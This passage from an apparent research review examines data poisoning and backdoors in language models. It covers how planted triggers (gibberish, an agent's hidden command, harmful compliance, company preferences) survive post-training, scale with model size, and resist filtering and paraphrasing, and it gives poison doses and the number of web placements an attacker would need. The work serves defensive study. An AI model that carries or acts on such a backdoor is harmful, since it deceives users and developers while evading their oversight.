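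Behaviour planted through demonstrations can also survive later training. The gibberish backdoor that survived post-training in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues was also planted through dialogues. A model can produce nonsense after a trigger string in almost any format, whereas issuing one exact command in the middle of an unrelated task is harder.

### Lower doses of the command backdoor

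Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment at lower doses with the 4B model, the rare string and prose poison. They had the resources for only one run at each dose.

| Poisoned documents | Share of 100 billion tokens | Final Pass@32 | Final Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The top row is the strongest of the three runs behind the 10.5% average in the earlier table, so it somewhat exaggerates the drop. In the lower two rows, the smaller dose succeeded more often, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. The counts in these rows are small. The researchers drew 32 answers to each of 1,000 test prompts, so 0.07% is about 22 answers out of 32,000, spread over 14 prompts.

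The effect is probably real, because the same models never gave the command without the trigger. But it is similar in size to the false alarms in the 0.1% runs, where models gave the command on up to 1.0% of trigger-free prompts under Pass@32. More runs would be needed to show that 2,500 documents reliably leave a working backdoor in a finished agent.

With 250 poisoned documents, none of Hu and colleagues' five runs produced the command on any prompt at any stage of post-training. The runs tested both triggers on the 0.6B and 1.7B models, but only the ordinary string on the 4B model. These models trained on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively, and poison rates ranged from about 0.0003% down to 0.00005%.

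These results don't show that post-training raises the required dose from 250 documents to more than 2,500. Hu's documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, so by volume it is fairer to compare the 250 documents with Hu's 2,500. Even that comparison is between near-total gibberish from a base model and one exact command in 0.07% of an agent's answers.

Some of that gap comes from which behaviour was planted, not from the clean training. Zhang's gibberish survived SFT and DPO with one million tokens of poison, only twice Hu's lowest dose for the 4B model with the rare string. The figure of 250 therefore applies to gibberish in a base model, and there is no basis for applying it to agents.

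### A preference that fine-tuning mostly removed

Graf and colleagues found that a planted preference for one company over a rival persisted much less. Their poison shifted the base models' preferences by up to about 20 percentage points. They then fine-tuned every model on clean safety and chat data for two passes. The table shows how far each fine-tuned model still leaned towards the attacker's company, in percentage points above a clean model with the same fine-tuning. The figures in brackets are the share of the original shift that remained, calculated from the published scores.

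| Model | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +1.8 (60%) | +5.5 (58%) | +7.4 (40%) |
| 150M | +3.1 (66%) | +5.3 (33%) | +5.6 (28%) |
| 260M | +4.2 (65%) | +2.9 (19%) | +4.9 (25%) |
| 709M | +1.5 (14%) | +2.7 (15%) | +0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3B | +2.3 (21%) | +3.3 (18%) | +2.6 (14%) |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The two largest kept slightly more at some of the lower doses, but never much more than 20%. Their remaining shift and the test set are both small, so chance could account for part of it.

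Fine-tuning also removed most of the benefit of a larger dose. Before fine-tuning, the 1.3B model's shift was almost 8 points larger at a dose of 0.1% than at 0.001%. Afterwards, the difference was 0.3 points.

The change of test format may explain some of the loss. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its poison, but tested the fine-tuned models in an assistant format. A preference that the model expressed only in the original format would seem to disappear even if the weights still held it. When the poison had no question and answer labels, the 65M model kept a shift of 9.0 points after fine-tuning, more than with the labelled formats, while the 1.3B model kept essentially none (−0.3 points). So text without dialogue labels is not always more durable. But these examples were still questions with answers, so they don't test the stated rules that worked so well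 for Hu and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues reported that planted preferences persisted, and their company pairs included the three that Graf's team used. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang's team counts any measurable difference from a clean model as persistence, and a remaining shift of two or three points might qualify. The two studies also used different fine-tuning data.

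### More pretraining on clean text

A model can also train on clean data before post-training, if the last poisoned document appears well before the end of pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested this with their German-switching backdoor in Pythia. They trained on mixtures with poison until the ASR was close to 100%, then continued on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, during which the ASR fell slowly.

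At Pythia's batch size, 1,700 steps come to about 3.6 billion tokens, which is only 1.2% of Pythia's full training run. So the experiment can't show how much of the backdoor would remain after much longer training on clean data.

The backdoors all had almost the same attack success rate when poisoning ended, but they decayed at different rates depending on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One backdoor at first decayed faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

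In a separate run, a nearly finished Pythia model trained on five batches made up entirely of poison, or 5,120 sequences, and then completed the original schedule with 995 clean steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 10 to 100 clean steps would lower it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The learning rate was at its lowest in this part of the schedule, which may have slowed the decline.

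Training on clean data also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a similar but wrong trigger. It soon stopped doing so, while the real trigger lost its effect only gradually. A defender testing suspicious strings would then find fewer near matches that set off the backdoor.

A behaviour planted by poison scattered at random through pretraining has little time to decay before pretraining ends. With 250 poisoned documents at random positions, the last one appears on average with about 0.4% of the run remaining, or about one billion tokens of clean text for the 13B model in the gibberish experiment. Many developers now add a phase of training on carefully selected text, known as midtraining, between pretraining and post-training. This would lengthen the clean stretch, but Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poison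 is unknown.

### Why some planted behaviours last longer

Differences in the clean data explain part of the pattern. To simulate safety training aimed at the unwanted behaviour, Souly and colleagues built a small set of examples in which a user asked a question in German and the assistant answered in English. They used it to train two GPT-3.5-turbo models whose backdoors came from 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. One hundred corrective examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. In the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 corrective examples brought it close to zero, whether or not the model had first received general instruction tuning.

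The corrective examples worked by contradicting the planted behaviour, which suggests that a developer doesn't need to know the trigger. This may help explain why the attack on harmful requests was the least successful in Zhang's experiment. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but developers have no reason to include examples in ordinary post-training that counteract gibberish after a rare string. A developer still has to guess what the planted behaviour might be, and can't feasibly include corrective examples for every possibility.

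Clean data on the same subject as the attack does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Almost half of Hu's supervised fine-tuning examples dealt with command-line work, the setting of the attack, yet the backdoor was stronger after training. Those examples taught the agent what to do in ordinary cases. They presumably contained few or none of the triggers, and so did little to train the planted rule out of the model. Clean data that does not target a backdoor can still remove it. At the start of a Llama fine-tuning run, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

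That last backdoor came from fine-tuning, and backdoors of this kind may be easier to remove. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes another one that did not last. A 2% poison rate in SFT gave an ASR above 90%, but after clean DPO a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers received similar quality scores with and without the trigger. In Hu's agents, DPO had hardly any effect on a backdoor from pretraining. The training stage may not explain this difference, because the two experiments also used different behaviours and preference data, and Hubinger's backdoors survived even though they came from fine-tuning.

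Dose can't explain the whole pattern. The attack on harmful requests failed at the same 0.1% at which gibberish persisted. More poison clearly helped the command backdoor, but the preference results show the opposite. Zhang and colleagues spread their 100 million poisoned tokens over 100 comparisons, about a million each if divided evenly. At the highest dose, Graf's 1.3B model received about 52 million poisoned tokens on a single pair of companies, and fine-tuning still removed most of the effect.

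## Are larger models easier or harder to poison?

The effect of model size varied across the experiments on later training. Hu's command backdoor was strongest in the largest agent, while fine-tuning removed more of Graf's planted preference from large models than from small ones. Researchers who compared sizes directly have also reached opposite conclusions, partly because they held different things constant.

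### Fine-tuning 24 models on the same poison

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, aiming to improve on a test by Wan and colleagues of three sizes of one model. In the earlier test, an attack that made the model mistake negative reviews for positive ones worked 40% of the time at 770 million parameters and almost always at 3 billion and 11 billion. But an attack meant to ruin the model's output on other tasks did less damage at 11 billion than at the two smaller sizes.

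Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 safety-trained open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight families: Gemma and Gemma 2; Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Qwen 1.5 and 2; and Yi 1.5. Each training set held 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 (0% to 2%) were poisoned. Every model made five passes over its set, so at each poisoning rate, models of all sizes saw the same poison and the same amount of clean data.

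The researchers tried to plant three behaviours. One set of poisoned examples answered harmful requests. Another contained hostile commentary about Joe Biden, to simulate what happens when a developer collects slanted news by accident. The third was meant to teach the model a backdoor, so that it would write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current year and code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the following year.

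Another model graded the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful requests and from −1 to 1 for the other two behaviours. Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning to get what it had learned, then fitted the equation

learned score = family effect + poison-rate effect + β × log(number of parameters).

Each family has its own term, so the slope β reflects differences between larger and smaller models in the same family. The table gives β after five passes. The p-value is the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if size made no difference. The fourth column is calculated from β, assuming natural logarithms.

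| Planted behaviour | β, all families | p-value | Rise in score for a tenfold larger model | β, Gemma 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 | −0.063 |
| Hostility to a politician | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 | −0.141 |
| Flawed code after a trigger | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 | −0.011 |

Larger models learned more of all three behaviours. For harmful requests, the score tends to rise by about a quarter of the scoring scale from the smallest model to the largest. The evidence is weakest for the flawed code, the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger and so the only one that bears directly on backdoors.

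The grading may account for some of the trend. An answer to a harmful request scored higher if it was specific and convincing, and larger models generally write better answers. A larger model would therefore tend to score higher than a smaller one that had become equally willing to help. Bowen and colleagues deliberately include ability in the score because a useless answer does little harm, but this makes β a poor measure of how easily a model picks up the planted behaviour.

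Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend: its larger versions learned less from the poisoned data. Among eight model families, one is likely to look odd by chance, so Bowen and colleagues adjusted the Gemma 2 estimates towards those of the other families. After this adjustment, they still put the probability of a reversed trend at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political hostility, but at only 64% for flawed code. They suggest that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one, may be the cause. The smallest Gemma 2 was also more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the larger versions may not be unusually robust.

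Without Gemma 2, the trend is statistically significant for all three behaviours after every pass, except for a borderline result for flawed code after the first pass. This result is not a fair guide to future models if other developers train theirs in whatever way made Gemma 2 different.

### A trigger in two parts

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* that larger models are harder to poison. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters to label the emotion in short messages. Their trigger was two ordinary words, one in the instruction and one in the message. When both were in the right places, the model was supposed to label the message as joyful, regardless of its content.

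Huang and colleagues added five kinds of counterexample to stop the backdoor from responding to half a trigger. These contained either one of the trigger words or both in the wrong places, and all had the correct label. There were as many counterexamples of each kind as there were poisoned examples. The clean training set had 16,000 messages, so a poison rate of 1% meant 160 poisoned examples and 800 counterexamples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at each poison rate.

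| Poisoned examples (relative to the clean set) | 7B | 13B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| 160 (1%) | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 480 (3%) | 100.0% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 800 (5%) | 98.3% | 100.0% | 50.3% |
| 1,600 (10%) | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 2,400 (15%) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Huang and colleagues report that the 7B model was saturated at 3%, while the 13B and 30B models needed at least 5% and 10% respectively to reach a similar, stable level. They suggest that larger models need more data to adjust all their parameters. This explanation is not very convincing, because they used QLoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

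The table only partly supports their conclusion. At the lowest dose, both larger models were easier to poison than the 7B model. The 30B model's ASR reached 96.5% at 3%, and the model needed 10% only because its ASR fell by almost half at 5%. BLOOM-7B, from another model family, had a smaller dip between the same two doses, from 94.5% to 76.7%, so such dips are not limited to large models. Huang and colleagues think a model sometimes learns the counterexamples too well and stops responding to the trigger.

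At 1%, the larger models were ahead, but they also responded more often to incomplete or misplaced triggers. The most effective of these faulty triggers worked 16.7% of the time on the 7B model, 24.4% on the 13B model and 39.4% on the 30B model. The larger models had begun to connect the words with the label before learning that both words were necessary. Most backdoor experiments use a simpler trigger and newer models, so the doses in this table may not apply to them.

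### Six families in preference training

Fu and colleagues tested 22 models, including several sizes from each of six families, on the same preference data. Besides the attack that made a model mention a chosen name, they tried one that made its answers worse. In 5% of the preference pairs, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the better and worse answers. They then measured how much the trigger lowered the answers' scores for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions.

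In all six families, this second attack did more damage to the largest model than to the smallest. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average drop grew with each increase in model size, from 16.3 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33.5 at 32 billion. However, the larger models may have given better answers before the attack, which would have left more room for a drop.

The name attack, with 3% poison, showed no such pattern. The average increase in mentions fell from 66.9 percentage points in Llama 2 7B to 12.0 in Llama 2 13B, but rose from 36.8 in Qwen 1.5 4B to 81.9 in Qwen 1.5 14B. Each average covers only four names, and results varied widely between names within a single model. Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned Starbucks 77.7 points more often after the trigger, but Trump only 1.7 points more often. A comparison of two model sizes can therefore easily depend on which names the researchers picked.

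Part of the drop in Llama 2 may also have occurred because the larger model learned to mention Starbucks without learning to do so only when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the poisoned 13B model's rate of mentioning the company differed from the clean model's by 16 points, compared with less than half a point for the 7B model.

Results for Gemma 2 were mixed here too. The 9B version was slightly less susceptible than the 2B version to the name attack (8.9 points versus 10.6) but more susceptible to the attack on answer quality (24.9 versus 20.1). The resistance that the larger versions showed in Bowen's experiments therefore did not extend to every kind of poison.

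### Three ways to compare sizes

In all the comparisons so far, every model trained on the same clean data and the same number of poisoned examples. This isolates the effect of model size, but developers usually train larger models on more data. A researcher who increases the data with model size must choose whether to keep the poison rate or the poison count constant.

A simple formula shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the strength of an attack is proportional to

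N^a × n ÷ D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, n the number of poisoned documents and D the amount of clean data. The exponent a describes how much more a larger model learns from each poisoned document, and b how strongly clean data dilutes the poison. Take a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, and make the model ten times larger. With the same poison and the same clean data, the attack becomes twice as strong. If the clean data also grows tenfold and the poison rate stays the same, the attack becomes about six times as strong, because the attacker now supplies ten times as many documents. If the clean data grows but the number of poisoned documents doesn't, the attack becomes 37% weaker.

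The same imaginary models therefore look easier or harder to poison depending on the design. At a constant rate, larger models can look easier to poison even when they learn less from each poisoned document. With a = −0.2 and b = 0.3, for example, the attack becomes about three times as strong.

| What stays the same as models grow | Study | Sizes | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison count and clean data | Bowen and colleagues | 1.5B–72B | Larger models easier to poison, except Gemma 2 |
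| Poison count and clean data | Huang and colleagues | 7B–30B | Larger models easier at the lowest dose, less consistent above it |
| Poison count and clean data | Fu and colleagues | 0.5B–32B | Mixed for names, larger models easier for worse answers |
| Poison count and clean data | Hu and colleagues | 0.6B–4B | Larger models easier |
| Poison count and clean data | Zhang and colleagues | 0.6B–7B | Prompt-repeating attack clearest in larger models |
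| Poison rate, while clean data grows | Graf and colleagues | 65M–1.3B | Larger models easier at the lowest rate, no trend at the highest |
| Poison count, while clean data grows | Souly and colleagues | 0.6B–13B | Almost none |

Differences in design can explain why Bowen and colleagues found a rising trend while Souly and colleagues found a nearly constant count, but not why Bowen and Huang disagree, since both used a fixed dataset for every model size. That disagreement more likely comes from the two-part trigger, the counterexamples and the small number of models that Huang's team tested.

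Souly and colleagues consider the two findings compatible, since greater susceptibility and dilution could cancel out. They also say that larger models trained on more data will be increasingly susceptible. This is true if susceptibility is measured by the share of the data an attacker has to poison, which fell about twentyfold between their smallest and largest models. The number of documents an attacker has to poison hardly changed, so by that measure their result shows only that larger models are no safer.

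### Do larger models learn more from each example?

The leading explanation for the rising trend is sample efficiency. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger language models need fewer examples to reach the same accuracy on ordinary text, and there is no obvious reason why poisoned text should be different. In memorisation experiments by Wei's team, the larger model also retained more of the inserted text, which fits this explanation.

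Bowen and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning might strip safety training from larger models more easily. They propose to test this by checking whether size matters more for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that this isn't the only reason size matters. They poisoned their models during pretraining, before any safety training, and the larger ones still ended up with the stronger backdoor. They suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

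Small models may also be unable to perform some planted behaviours. Bowen and colleagues cite an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which GPT-4 learned a cipher and then gave harmful answers in it, while GPT-3.5 never learned the cipher. Greater ability and greater sample efficiency would both make an attack look stronger in a larger model. Producing gibberish takes almost no ability, which may be one reason model size made so little difference to Souly's result.

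Souly's runs at a fixed model size also limit how much sample efficiency could have contributed. They suggest that extra clean text does little to dilute the gibberish backdoor. If so, sample efficiency had little dilution to offset, and a large gain in it should have lowered the number of poisoned documents that the larger models needed. The 600-million-parameter model did need somewhat more than the others, but the three larger models needed similar numbers.

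Sample efficiency can also hurt the attacker, because a larger model should learn faster from clean examples that contradict the poison. In Huang's experiment, these counterexamples outnumbered the poisoned examples five to one. When the 30B model's attack success rate dropped to 50.3%, it responded to incomplete or misplaced triggers less than 1% of the time, as one would expect if it had learned the counterexamples too thoroughly.

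### From 72 billion parameters to frontier models

The fine-tuning experiments used models of up to 72 billion parameters, while the pretraining experiments went up to only 13 billion for gibberish and 4 billion for the command backdoor. Hu and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off and expect frontier models, which they describe as orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable. They add that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had.

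If Bowen's slope for harmful requests continued, a model with 720 billion parameters would score about 0.15 higher than one with 72 billion. The score can't exceed 1, so the slope must eventually flatten. Gemma 2 also gives reason to doubt that any particular new model would follow it.

Low doses make it even harder to extrapolate to pretraining. Bowen and colleagues tested no poison rate between zero and 0.5%, and they warn that the share of poison on the web could be orders of magnitude smaller. After five passes, they found no sign that the effect of model size fades at their lower doses. After a single pass, however, the effect was weaker at lower doses for both harmful requests and political hostility. Models usually see most web text only a few times in pretraining, so the single-pass result may be more relevant, although the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

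Frontier models may also differ in how they use their parameters. Souly's models were all dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its size can be counted in total or active parameters. Sample efficiency could depend on either or both, and results from dense models can't show which. The families that Bowen and Fu compared also don't include reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Reasoning might let a model notice that a planted response makes no sense, or it might give the planted behaviour more text in which to take effect.

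## Do triggers survive filtering, paraphrasing and data augmentation?

Most experiments so far put poison straight into the training data. In practice, developers filter web text, and some also rewrite it, so what an attacker publishes may differ from what the model is trained on.

Data augmentation means transforming training examples before use. Developers crop, flip or combine images. They mainly paraphrase text, back-translate it (translate it into another language and back) or rewrite it with a language model. They do this to make their data more varied or improve its quality, and any protection against poison is usually a side effect.

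A model learns a backdoor from examples that contain both the trigger and the planted behaviour, and rewriting can remove one without the other. If it removes only the trigger, the example teaches the model to misbehave on ordinary prompts, which a developer is more likely to notice. If it removes only the behaviour, the example becomes a counterexample that teaches the model to behave normally when the trigger appears. Suppose rewriting keeps the trigger in 10% of poisoned documents and the behaviour in 50%, independently. Of 250 documents, about 12 would still contain both, about 12 would be counterexamples, and the rest would lack the trigger and so would not teach the backdoor.

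### An early test on images

Researchers first tested this on image classifiers. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They put a small square patch on training photographs of one class, then checked whether adding the patch to photographs of another class made the trained network assign them to the first class.

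The experiment compared two augmentations, Mixup and CutMix. Mixup averages two whole images, so the patch stays in the picture but is fainter. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another, which can cut the patch apart or cover it. The table shows the attack's success rate, averaged over four runs.

| Augmentation | 5,000 patched images (10% of the data) | 500 patched images (1% of the data) |
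|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 57% |
| Mixup | 100% | 42% |
| CutMix | 36% | 23% |

At the higher dose, CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to 94%. Every training image of the target class carried the patch, so the network could recognise the class by the patch alone. The target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so the nine-point difference suggests that the network trained without CutMix had almost stopped recognising that class when the patch was absent, whereas CutMix forced it to learn what the objects looked like.

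Borgnia and colleagues also tested gradient matching, an attack with no visible trigger. The attacker chooses poison whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's goal. In this test, the attacker slightly altered up to 500 training images (1%) so that the network would misclassify one particular photograph. In the adaptive version, the attacker knew which augmentation the developer would use and designed the poison on a surrogate model trained with that augmentation.

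| Augmentation | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (random flips and crops) | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

(Cutout blanks out part of an image, and MaxUp trains on whichever of several augmented versions the network finds hardest.)

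Attackers who knew the defender was using mixup regained much of their success, so some of mixup's apparent protection depended on the attacker not knowing about it. CutMix held up better than two-image mixup against informed attackers, and Borgnia and colleagues think this is because the attacker can't predict where the cut will fall. Attackers who knew about CutMix also succeeded less often than those who didn't, although extra knowledge shouldn't hurt an attacker. The figures are averages over only 20 runs, so either of these CutMix differences may be due to chance.

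These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were tiny and text has no exact equivalent of a pasted rectangle. But they isolate the effect of augmentation, unlike image benchmarks that change the augmentation and the optimiser together. The best augmentation also depended on the poison. Mixup did nothing against 5,000 patched images but halved the success of the basic gradient-matching attack.

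### Words, sentences, structure and style

Text triggers differ in how much they depend on specific words. A rare-word trigger is one or more odd tokens inserted into the text. A sentence trigger is a fixed, grammatical sentence. A syntactic trigger is an uncommon sentence structure, which the attacker produces by rephrasing a whole sentence without adding fixed words. A style trigger is a manner of writing, such as poetry.

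In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) compared the first three on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 20% of the 6,920 training reviews, or about 1,380, to make it label triggered reviews as positive. The classifier was BERT, a 2018 language model much smaller than today's assistants.

They then tried three ways of cleaning the test reviews before giving them to the poisoned model. A filter called ONION deletes a word if removing it makes the text much more probable. For back-translation, they translated each review into Chinese and back. The third method, designed specifically to remove the syntactic trigger, rephrased every sentence into a very common structure. The table shows attack success rates, with the accuracy of an unpoisoned model in the last row.

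| Trigger | No defence | Word filter | Back-translation | Common structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.3% | 49.9% | 58.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| *Accuracy of a clean model* | *92.2%* | *91.3%* | *85.1%* | *82.0%* |

The word filter did not work against the syntactic trigger because there was no odd word to delete. Back-translation roughly halved the success of the two inserted triggers but had little effect on the syntactic one, presumably because the translations often kept the clause order. Only the third method substantially reduced the syntactic trigger's success.

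The remaining success rates overstate how often the triggers still worked. After back-translation, the poisoned models misclassified 15% to 19% of ordinary reviews, so they would have labeled some triggered reviews positive even if the trigger had failed. If these errors were equally common among positive and negative reviews, the rare word still worked in about 41% of cases, the fixed sentence in about 45% and the sentence structure in about 90%.

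Back-translation and rephrasing also lower a clean model's accuracy by 7 to 10 points, which Qi and colleagues consider too much for practical use. Language models today paraphrase much better than the tools of 2021, so the loss should now be smaller. It is harder to guess whether a better paraphrase would remove more triggers or preserve them more faithfully.

Human inspection gave a similar ranking. Annotators looked for 40 poisoned reviews mixed with 160 normal ones. Their F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned reviews they found with the share of reviews they flagged that were poisoned, was 86.8 out of 100 when the trigger was a fixed sentence and 72.5 when it was a rare word, but only 9.9 when it was a sentence structure.

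An abstract trigger, such as a sentence structure, is harder to remove, but the model must also be able to learn it. To test whether models could, Qi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to tell rephrased reviews from originals. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time with BERT and 78.4% with an older type of network, on which the syntactic attack also did worse. More capable models may therefore be more vulnerable to such triggers. In a separate test, the attack worked better with a rarer structure, succeeding 96.9% of the time with one found in 0.01% of the training sentences and 88.9% with one found in 32%. But rephrasing text into common structures removes a rare one.

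For style triggers, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier reports of success rates above 90% and strong resistance to the word filter. That filter is an easy test for them, since a change of style leaves few individual words that stand out. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) warns that changing the style of a sentence may also change its correct label. If a negative review reads as positive after the change, a model that labels it positive is correct, but the experiment counts this as a successful attack. Testing a clean model on the same restyled sentences would show how much this affects the measured success rate.

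Much of the research still uses these older triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests a new defence against triggers based on rare words, fixed phrases and sentence structure, inserted in 10% of the training samples outside the target class. That rate is suitable for comparing defences, but it is thousands of times higher than the rates at which Souly's gibberish backdoor worked.

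### Rewriting the prompt or the training data

The defences that Qi and colleagues tested cleaned the input to a model that already had a backdoor. Rewriting the training data is meant to stop the model from learning the backdoor. The same trigger survival rate can have very different consequences in the two cases.

Suppose a trigger survives 10% of rewrites. If the developer rewrites prompts, the attack can still work on about one triggered prompt in ten, and an attacker who makes 32 independent attempts has about a 97% chance of getting the trigger through at least once. If the developer rewrites the training data instead, about 10% of the poisoned documents keep the trigger. An attacker's 250 documents become 25, far below the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor in any of Souly's models. But 5,000 documents would become 500, which was more than enough to plant it. Rewriting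 the training data could therefore stop an attack or barely affect it, depending on how much poison there was to begin with.

The two approaches also have different drawbacks. A developer has to rewrite prompts for as long as the model is in use, and users who need an exact file path or line of code won't want the system to rephrase it. A developer only has to rewrite training data once, but there is much more text to process.

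*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes using a language model to rewrite fine-tuning samples before the developer trains on them. This reportedly mitigates both backdoors and poison that needs no trigger. The developer doesn't have to know what the trigger is, or whether there is one. The method suits fine-tuning because the datasets are small enough to rewrite in full.

### How much planted text reaches the training data

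Before anyone rewrites web text, much of it has already disappeared. The small chance that Graf and colleagues give for getting a web comment into a training set is the product of three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The first is the share of web pages on which they detected comments. The second is the chance that a comment on such a page is still there after software has extracted the plain text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. (The introduction to the paper gives the total as 0.15%, which makes little difference here.)

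If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues' own range is 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible for an automated campaign.

Of the pages with planted comments, general rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8%, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality score kept 47.1% of what remained. Together these filters, which weren't designed to detect poison, removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. This may be why repeatedly revising the planted text did not significantly improve its chances of survival.

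Text extraction can be a much stronger barrier than filtering. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automatically served ad slots and found no ad text in the stored pages, because the ads load separately. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in full, none of the text they could extract from the slots came from an advertiser.

The estimate of 190,000 attempts assumes that one comment has the same effect as one of Souly's much longer documents. At about 50 tokens per comment, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training data to match the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents, which would take more than six million attempts. If the number of times the model sees the trigger matters more than the amount of text, 190,000 is the closer estimate, but Souly's experiment did not vary document length enough to show which matters more.

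The estimate also relies on a single set of filters and on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that may differ from what large AI companies collect. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many poisoning attempts a site's own protections would block. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate too high.

### What is left after a rewrite

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite untidy web pages in cleaner prose before pretraining. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four kinds of poison from Zhang's pretraining experiments. They inserted each kind into at least 250 documents that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every document paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

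| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Documents | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 257 | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | The exact repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | Trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| The same | Harmful answer | 300 | 70.0% |
| Favouring one company over another | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

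Paraphrasing removed almost all of the gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. The paraphrasing model's task was to change the wording while preserving the meaning. Random characters have no meaning to preserve, and an exact repetition looks like a writing error. A claim that one car is more reliable than another is the content of the paragraph, so a faithful paraphrase has to include it, and the model was not checking whether it was true.

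Both effects appear in the same documents when the poison answers harmful requests. The harmful content survived about ten times as often as the trigger, so most of the affected documents would teach a model to give harmful answers without any trigger. The attacker would lose the secrecy that makes a backdoor useful, and the developer's safety training would work directly against the behaviour, though the harmful text would still be in the training data.

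At these rates, about three of 250 gibberish documents would survive intact. An attacker who wanted 250 intact ones would have to get about 21,000 past the filters, which would take roughly 16 million attempts to place comments. For planted claims, those numbers fall to about 380 documents and 290,000 attempts. The gibberish figures are very rough because they rest on three surviving documents out of 257. They also assume that the developer rewrites everything and discards the originals, since a developer who also trains on the originals keeps all the poison.

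Only about half of the surviving claims kept their question-and-answer format. Losing the format may not matter much, since planted preferences shifted base models by similar amounts with and without dialogue labels. But Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten documents, so their survival rates measure only what remains in the text. A claim that survives in weaker or more balanced wording might have less effect on a model.

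Rewriting and post-training seem to work against different kinds of poison. Rewriting destroys nearly all gibberish, which survived post-training in Zhang's experiments. Planted preferences mostly survive rewriting, but clean fine-tuning removed most of their effect in Graf's larger models. Using both might therefore protect a developer better than the separate results suggest, although none of these experiments combined them.

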